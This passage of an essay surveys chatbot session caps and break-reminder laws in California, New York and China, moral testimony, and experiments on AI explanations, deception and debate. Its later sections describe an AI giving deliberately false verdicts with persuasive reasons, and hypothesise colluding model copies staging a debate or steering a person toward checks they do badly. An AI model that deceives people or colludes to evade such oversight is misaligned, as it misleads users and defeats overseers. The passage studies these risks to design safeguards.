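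California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025. Its periodic notice is also required every three hours but protects fewer people, because it applies only to a user "the operator knows is a minor". Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, the chatbot must by default also remind these users to take a break, in addition to telling them that it isn't human. Adults get a notice only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human.

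An earlier draft would have required the three-hour notices for all users, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Operators would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. That duty addressed the reasons people keep using a chatbot, while the notices reach them only after three hours of use.

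China's rules have been in force since 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with four other government bodies, and they apply to AI services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction. A Japanese law firm published a full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), whose title means interim measures for managing human-like AI interaction services. Several of the articles concern time or ways to leave:

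- Article 18 requires a reminder about time spent for every two hours of continuous use, in the conversation itself or in a pop-up window. If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also remind the user prominently that an AI is writing the replies.
- Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Providers must also offer a mode for minors with settings that include time limits, and must switch users into it once they identify them as minors.
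- Article 19 requires an easy way out. When a user asks to leave, by closing a window or using a keyword, for example, the provider must stop promptly and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation.

Lawyers disagree about whom the two-hour rule covers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence without that condition, and Just Security also reads it as applying to users of any age. If that reading is right, the rule sets the strictest of the three intervals, though it still requires only a reminder. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that platforms must "limit excessive use", but no article of the rules makes a provider end an adult's conversation for running too long.

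China's fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. In New York, two days of violations could cost as much. But Chinese regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would hurt a large company much more.

### How much conversation fits under each limit

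Microsoft's limits were in turns and the laws' limits are in hours, so they are hard to compare directly. The last column of the table converts the time limits to turns using the pace of the British persuasion study, in which people averaged seven exchanges in nine minutes. People chatting with an AI companion may be faster or slower.

| Limit | Who it covers | Threshold | What happens | Exchanges by then |
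|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | All users | 5 turns a session | The session ends | 5 |
| Bing, after the increases | All users | 30 turns a session | The session ends | 30 |
| Character.AI, from October 2025 | Under-18s | 2 hours a day, then no open-ended chat | Chat ends for the day, later for good | About 93, later none |
| China, July 2026 | Users of human-like services | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Reminder about time | About 93 |
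| New York, November 2025 | Users of AI companions | The start, then every 3 hours | Notice that no human is replying | About 140 |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every 3 hours | The same notice, with a suggestion to take a break | About 140 |

These intervals are very long compared with the time influence took in the experiments. Nine minutes were enough to shift opinions in the British study. Most of the collapses in *SPINE* happened within ten turns, which would take about 13 minutes at the same pace. The 12 agreeing replies that could mislead Chandra and colleagues' simulated user would take about 15 minutes. Seven conversations of that length would fit before the first Chinese reminder, and eleven before the next notice in New York.

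Few people may ever see these reminders. In the four-week trial of daily use, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. But the trial didn't recruit people for their attachment to a companion app, and such people may talk for hours. The laws seem to be written for them. A reminder every two or three hours makes more sense for someone who has been chatting since the afternoon and hasn't eaten than for someone trying to make a decision.

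### What the limits were for

Microsoft limited conversations to keep the AI on track. Character.AI did so to protect minors, under pressure from lawsuits. OpenAI lists its reminders among changes meant for people in distress, along with better recognition of crises and more links to hotlines. New York's lawmakers worried about emotional attachment, and China's regulators worried about dependence and addiction.

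Of these rules, only China's mentions manipulation. Article 8 forbids providers to lead users into unreasonable decisions through psychological manipulation or similar means, where this harms the users' lawful rights and interests. Article 10 adds that controlling users' psychology may not be a goal of the service. The two-hour reminder is a separate duty, and its message is about how long the person has been talking.

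Article 8 combines what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm with outcome harm. A provider breaks the rule only if it interferes with the user's reasoning and the user loses something as a result. A chatbot that manipulated the man into the right decision about his mother would probably not break it. It may also be hard to prove that a decision was unreasonable, or that the chatbot caused it.

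The Chinese rules also exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. This is understandable in a law about AI companions, but the most persuasive AI in the British study changed people's minds with facts and evidence, which is what a question-answering service supplies. A person could spend an hour with an ordinary assistant and come away with a changed view about a vaccine or an election, and the rules wouldn't cover the conversation.

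Of these cases, Bing's attempt to convince a married man that he loved the chatbot instead of his wife came closest to manipulation. Microsoft treated this as confusion, probably rightly, since nothing suggests the model was pursuing a plan. The cap would also have restricted a scheming chatbot, but only until the user opened the next session.

### Do reminders and caps change behaviour?

There don't seem to be any published evaluations of turn caps or break reminders in chatbots. Companies could easily run them. OpenAI, for example, could show its reminder to a random half of its users and compare how long the two halves talk that day and that week. It may have run a test like this when adjusting the reminders, but it hasn't reported results.

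The laws will produce some data, but not all of it will be useful. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the reports must include how often the operator referred users to crisis services. Those counts won't show whether anyone took a break. China's authorities may learn more, because Articles 22 and 23 of its rules require providers with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users to send them a safety assessment that covers how long people use the service. Comparing those figures from before and after July 2026 could reveal a large effect, but the rules don't require anyone to publish them.

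Video services have also used break reminders, but a reminder changes less in a chatbot. YouTube's reminder pauses the video until the viewer dismisses it, and is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off for adults, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*. Without the pause, the video would keep playing even if the viewer did nothing. A chatbot already waits for the user to type, so a pop-up after forty messages only asks the user to repeat a choice they have made with each message.

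A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the interval between reminders matters. Suppose that 1,000 people would each chat for six hours without a break, and that one in ten stops for good at each reminder. With a reminder every three hours, 100 people leave halfway, which cuts 300 of the 6,000 hours, or 5%. A reminder every two hours cuts about 10%, and one every hour about 22%. If half of those who leave switch to another chatbot for the rest of the six hours, each reduction halves.

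The calculation also assumes that people take the fifth reminder as seriously as the first, but they may well learn to click it away. Reminders at fixed intervals make this more likely, because they interrupt someone finishing a letter in the same way as someone in trouble. *Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for reducing smartphone overuse that tries to choose better moments, using AI to adapt its prompts to the user and explain them. A chatbot could do the same, but then the AI, or the company that profits from the conversation, would decide when to tell the user it's time to stop.

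### Ways around a limit

Every limit described here counts use of a single service. Someone who spends an hour and fifty minutes with one companion app and the same with another has talked for nearly four hours without triggering China's reminder. China's measures also don't specify how long a break must be to reset the count of continuous use, so a provider might reset it after a short pause.

Age limits work only if the service knows who is a child. California's rule requires reminders only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so a teenager who enters a false birth date gets no reminder. Using a second account in a parent's name would have the same effect. China's measures require providers to take effective steps to identify minors and to let users complain about mistakes. Character.AI also checks users' ages. But better checks may require adults to give proof of age to a company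 that already holds their private conversations.

A reminder is the easiest limit to get past, because the user only has to dismiss it. A hard stop works better within its own service, but it gives people more reason to go elsewhere, possibly to an app with fewer safeguards. When Bing ended a session after five turns, the user could start a new one, but a sixteen-year-old who lost access to a Character.AI companion in November 2025 could not start again on the same service.

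Some people will lose something they rely on. Xinhua notes that people use AI companions for mental health support and for the care of children and the elderly, and China's measures encourage companionship for older people. Character.AI gave its young users less than four weeks' notice and shrank their daily allowance during that time. That may be gentler than an overnight ban, but someone who talks to a character every evening would spend those weeks knowing the conversations were about to end.

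A hard time limit can also end a conversation when stopping is dangerous. If someone first mentions suicide at an hour and fifty-nine minutes, a two-hour limit would cut them off a minute later. China's Article 13 requires the provider to intervene in such an emergency and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers that combine a hard time limit with a duty like this need an exception for emergencies, and the AI or a monitor has to recognize when one occurs.

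### The case for a weak pause

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defends the notices by arguing that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it and react to it as if it were human. The reminder "interrupts that process", he told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the notice tells people nothing new or that they can dismiss it, because it makes them step back from the conversation for a moment, and some will decide to stop.

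This is plausible, and the logs that Moore and colleagues collected give it some indirect support. Conversations continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, so a message contradicting such claims might shorten them. But all 19 people in that group believed that the chatbot was sentient, which is different from believing that it was human. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a conscious machine can still agree with everything in New York's notice.

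The notice looks even weaker as protection against persuasion. Costello and colleagues' AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who had been told beforehand that it would try to change their minds, a much more pointed warning than "this is not a human". Those people were hearing mostly good evidence, so it was reasonable for them to be convinced. The experiment didn't test whether a warning helps more against bad arguments.

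The pause may have more effect than the words. Hackenburg and colleagues delayed their AI's replies by 90 seconds, which may have given people time to think of objections, but they did so before every reply, not once in a hundred exchanges.

Other parts of these rules protect the user's choice more directly. China's Article 19 forbids a service to talk users out of leaving once they have decided to go. Some measures bring in another person. Guardians in China can receive safety alerts and see a summary of a child's use, and OpenAI notifies parents when its system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. A parent who asks what is going on might offer an outside view, which a delay alone doesn't provide. These measures mostly cover minors and emergencies, so an adult who has spent a calm hour with a chatbot deciding about his mother's care would have to think of asking someone himself.

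## What do people lose when they get an answer without the reasons?

Suppose the man deciding about his mother's care found an adviser whose moral judgment was always sound but who would say only "yes" or "no". He asks whether to move her into a care home against her wishes, hears "yes", and moves her. Nobody has misled him and he has done the right thing but, as with the oracle's verdict, he can't tell his sister why it was right.

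Philosophers call this relying on moral testimony, or taking someone's word on a moral question. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that hearing the answer from someone else doesn't give a person moral understanding. Paulina Sliwa, who disagrees with her in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Hills's idea of understanding as the abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. The man has none of these abilities for this decision. If a new drug made his mother much steadier on her feet, someone who understood why she had to move could work out whether she still did, but he would have to ask again.

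A standard example is Eleanor, who has always eaten meat and comes to see that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking about it further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers feel that she has made some mistake, although they would see nothing odd in her asking the same friend for the capital of Mongolia.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses three possible problems with relying on moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, testimony may be unable to pass it on, and relying on it may damage a person's character. Hills's 2009 article also appeals to virtue, saying that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*) and doesn't just have access to one. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* mentions a Kantian explanation of the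 problem. If morality requires people to act because it is their duty, someone who acts only because a friend told him to doesn't meet that requirement.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) defends people like Eleanor. It accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge, and that understanding matters in ways that knowledge doesn't. But this shows only that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, not that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. The man can accept the "yes" and then think about why it is right, much as a pupil can work backwards from the answer to a sum to find the method.

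Sliwa replies that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. Someone who has nursed a parent may see that a particular move would be cruel before she can say why. If Sliwa is right, a paragraph of reasons from an AI might not give the man understanding either.

Both sides mostly discuss reliable advisers. A person who consults a capable AI can't be sure it is reliable, so reasons would also give him something to check.

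### When leaving evidence out helps

Reasons can also mislead, and courts have long kept some of them from juries. Alvin Goldman discussed this in a 1991 paper on epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what people learn to improve their judgment. He considers a natural principle that anyone who controls what evidence another person sees should share everything relevant that is easy to provide. Courts break this principle whenever they exclude hearsay or evidence of a defendant's past crimes or character. Goldman thinks such practices can be justified when they bring people closer to the truth.

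In the United States, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) compares such exclusions to blindfolding the jurors. Suppose jurors think a defendant 50% likely to be guilty, and an old conviction should raise this to 60%. If they overreact and go to 86%, they end up 26 points too high. If the judge keeps the conviction from them, they stay at 50%, which is only 10 points too low. (Some exclusions have nothing to do with accuracy and protect defendants' rights even when the jury would judge better with the evidence.)

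A cap that removes an AI's explanations could help in the same way if people give explanations too much weight. But a trial has safeguards that a chatbot lacks. The judge who excludes the evidence should have no stake in the verdict, and lawyers for both sides can argue about the exclusion. An AI that decides what to leave out may itself gain from the omission. Unlike jurors, though, the man could consent to the limit by choosing a short-answer adviser, knowing what he was giving up.

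### Do explanations help people catch an AI's errors?

Researchers can test whether people give explanations too much weight by showing some people an AI's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation. A useful explanation should make people follow the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If people follow the AI more often in both cases, the explanation has only raised their trust.

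Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people helped by the AI about 75%. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have looked like an improvement, and using the AI alone would have worked better still.

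Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time.

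Explanations did not reliably beat the confidence figure on any of the tasks. They tended to improve people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy even when the answer was wrong, perhaps because most people could see the mistakes for themselves.

A confidence figure is also very short, taking fewer than four bits when rounded to the nearest 10%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which an AI that expressed uncertainty helped people notice unreliable advice or rely on it less. But a manipulative AI could lie about its confidence.

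In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people facts about a student or a worker, along with GPT-4o's guess about whether the student had passed or the worker earned more than a certain amount. Some people saw only the guess, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't reliably change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder to tell good guesses from bad ones.

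### When the AI is lying

The AI's mistakes in those studies were unintentional. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that gave deliberately false verdicts. In the study, 589 Americans rated statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing the AI's verdict. Some people saw only "This is false" or "This is true", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

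False verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdicts alone had about 70% of the effect they had with explanations. An attacker limited to one word would keep most of their influence, at least among people willing to take an AI's word.

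False verdicts without explanations moved people further if they trusted AI more, but the extra effect of an explanation didn't reliably depend on trust. A cap that removes explanations might therefore protect sceptics of AI better than people who already trust it.

The deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably better protected. But participants found an explanation less credible when its conclusion didn't follow from its premises. GPT-3 is several generations old, and the researchers kept only its better explanations, so the results apply more to good deceptive explanations than to typical ones.

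### When an explanation helps

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations clearly helped on one task but not on the other. The tasks were LSAT questions and visual puzzles in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. In both experiments, the AI was right on exactly six questions out of ten. The table shows how often people followed the AI when it was right, how often they found the right answer when it was wrong, and how often they were right overall.

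| What people saw | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, the AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Puzzles, answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Puzzles, answer and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

(The 57% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

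On the LSAT questions, explanations improved overall accuracy by 24 points. About 16 of these points came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, and 8 from people correcting more of its wrong ones. The explanations therefore did more than raise trust, which alone would have led people to correct fewer errors. But even with explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

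On the puzzles, the differences between formats could be due to chance. But in a smaller experiment, 27 people solved 37% of the puzzles alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer, and 49% when an explanation was added. The explanation raised only their average confidence, from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation line by line against the text. A verbal explanation of a visual pattern or a headline's claim about vaccines is harder to check. This also fits the finding of Danry and colleagues that people are less convinced by bad logic, since readers can see that a conclusion doesn't follow even when they can't tell that a premise is false.

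The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, and they didn't test why explanations worked better on one task. They also tried the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used, which were at most two sentences long, and accuracy reached only 55.5%. Perhaps short explanations leave out the steps where a reader would spot a mistake.

Giving people more opportunity to check an AI's answers isn't always enough. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. The same researchers reanalysed an earlier study in which people could question an AI for as long as they liked. On factual questions, those who took more than one turn were less likely to get the answer right. People may ask more about harder questions,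 so this doesn't show that a one-turn limit would have helped.

### Two AI systems and a word limit

Designers can also limit the kind of message an AI sends rather than its size. For example, they can let an AI argue for an answer only if another AI argues against it. In the debates discussed earlier, the two sides narrowed their dispute to one small claim. In a simpler version, a judge reads both arguments and decides.

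Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Julian Michael and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, using debaters who had read a text that the judges couldn't see. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges in that study were more accurate after a debate than after consulting one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors with human advisers to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

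Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar experiments with AI debaters in 2024. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. With a single adviser, however, Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so did worse. This contrast is the best reason to expect debate to protect people from a very persuasive AI, because the skill that makes a lone adviser dangerous also helps an opposing debater expose it. But the benefit seems to depend on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. When judges had the same information as the debaters, later experiments found no consistent gain over letting the judges answer directly.

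Two newer experiments used judges with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. The participants judged 121 factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Over three rounds, they could question either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The models had to cite sources in both cases.

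Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each had three turns of at most 100 words.

| Experiment | What judges consulted | Right before | Right after |
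|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that a single adviser often talked judges out of the right answer. In 140 sessions, a judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer. Judges who consulted one adviser were also badly overconfident. On a standard measure of how well confidence matches results, where lower is better, they scored 0.335, while the debate judges scored 0.231. Someone who always said "50% sure" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges with one adviser did.

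Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than the table suggests. Their debate judges improved by 16 points, but they started ten points lower than the others, and judges who start below 50% on two-option questions would improve just by guessing. The percentages imply only 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the final gap of nine points could easily be chance. The study also had no debates without the word limit, so nobody can tell whether the limit hurt the judges' performance.

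They did run a test that bears on Hills's point about understanding. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Reading the debate shouldn't have helped them much if they had only learned which answer was right. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who were asked about the debated claim itself, but this is close enough to 50% that it may have been luck.

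The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate, because an adviser who is right half the time is no help to someone who simply follows its advice. Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic set-up, with 192 people and an AI that was right on 75% of questions. People talked to it freely, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. For example, if reading both sides made people nine percentage points more accurate on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong, a three-point loss on the rest would cancel the gain.

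An ordinary user who trusts a mostly reliable AI may therefore gain little from hearing an opponent. There is more reason to hear one when the AI might be trying to mislead the user, because past accuracy doesn't show that it is honest now.

AI judges are a less certain substitute for human ones. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the personal backgrounds of their human participants, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate. But Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate varied between models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. An overseer who relies on AI judges would need to test each one.

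### Quotations and steps that people can check

Another limit allows the AI to support its claims only with quotations from a given source. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the source without judging the argument. This stops an AI from inventing evidence but not from quoting selectively, and genuine quotations misled some of Ought's judges. Quotation checks therefore work better when an opponent has room to quote the sentences the first debater left out.

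Designers can also require an answer that people can verify step by step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who checks an AI's claim over several rounds and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

Suppose a check misses a false claim 30% of the time even when the person makes no mistake, and the person makes a mistake 10% of the time. A false claim then survives one round at most 40% of the time, and five independent rounds only about 1% of the time. But if every mistake by the person makes a check fail, and one failure is enough to reject a claim, five rounds will also reject about 41% of true claims. The person's error rate therefore limits how many rounds are useful.

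The rounds also have to be independent, because an AI that notices which checks a person does badly could steer its argument towards them. And the man has no standard for checking some steps, such as a claim that his mother's safety matters more than her wish to stay at home.

### Replies that only ask questions

An AI that may only ask questions can't tell anyone what to conclude. Danry and colleagues describe earlier work on AI-framed questioning, in which an AI turns the information behind its verdict into a question. Instead of saying that an argument confuses coincidence with cause, it might ask what else changed at the same time. These questions helped people recognize logically flawed statements better than either no feedback or explanations from an AI that was always right.

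But questions can steer people too. "What did she say about care homes before she was ill?" and "How would you feel if she fell again tonight?" are both reasonable questions to ask the man, but an AI that asked only one would push him one way. Danry and colleagues warn that misleading questions can create false memories, and that deception may be harder to detect when an AI takes part in a person's own thinking. Designers could limit the steering by having carers and doctors write the questions in advance, like the approved leaflets. The AI could still choose the order and skip some questions, so the man should see the whole list at the end.

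Another approach is to make people do more of the thinking before they see the AI's recommendation. Danry and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing healthy food in which restricting access to the AI's recommendations significantly reduced over-reliance. Participants found this more tiring, which may be why few products do it.

### One question in three formats

Suppose the man asks an AI whether he should move his mother, and its designers let it reply with only one bit. It answers "yes". He learns what the AI recommends but not why, so he can't tell whether the advice would still hold if he found a night carer. He does at least know that he hasn't been given a reason. The AI can mislead him only by giving the wrong answer, but he can't tell from a single answer how it chooses what to say. The judge would have the same problem with an unknown prosecutor.

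Now the designers allow it fifty words, and it writes:

"Yes. She has left the gas on twice this month and fell on Sunday, and nobody is with her at night. Most people with dementia settle within weeks of moving. Her refusal comes from her illness and a fear of change rather than a considered choice, so following it wouldn't be respecting her."

He knows about the gas and the fall, which may make him trust the rest of the answer. He can't easily check the claim that most people settle within weeks, and the last sentence assumes that a frightened person can't also have a considered view. The answer leaves out that a carer could stay overnight, and that years before her diagnosis she told him she would rather take risks at home. By Saunders's estimate, fifty words carry about 130 bits, which is above Christiano's unsafe level.

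Unlike the single word, the fifty words also give the man a reason he can repeat to his sister, and he may mistake that for understanding. Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how well they understand complicated things after a superficial explanation. If his sister asked what would change his mind, he would probably struggle to answer.

In the third format, two AI systems take opposite sides. Each has three turns of up to 100 words and may quote documents that he has supplied, and a program checks the quotations. The AI in favour of moving quotes a social worker's report that his mother is "not safe alone". The program confirms the quotation. The opposing AI points out that the sentence continues "at night without support", which the program also confirms, and suggests a night carer. The opposing AI also asks where the claim about settling within weeks comes from. The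 first AI can't name a source, but replies that a night carer wouldn't have prevented Sunday's fall, which happened at lunchtime.

The man now knows that the decision depends on whether someone can be with his mother during the day and how much weight to give a wish she expressed before she was ill. He can explain either choice to his sister. If a neighbour offers to come at lunchtime, he can see why that matters without asking again. This is fairly close to what Hills means by moral understanding, though he still has to decide for himself how much his mother's wish should count.

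The exchange could contain 600 words, or roughly 1,560 bits, which is too long for its size to protect him. His protection depends on each AI having a motive to expose the other. If both are copies of one model with a hidden aim, they might stage a disagreement about night carers and never mention that his mother could live with his sister. Two honest copies could also overlook that option, and a question that allows only "yes" or "no" makes this more likely. Giving each side the same number of words can also make a weak case look as respectable as a strong one. The debate experiments used questions with known answers, and three to four judges in ten still got them wrong.

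He and his sister could each read the exchange and write down a verdict before they talk. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate verdicts of judges in small groups after a debate, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident judges counted for more. Discussion among the judges did not make them more accurate. But he and his sister have to live with the decision together, and from the verdicts alone neither would learn the other's reasons.
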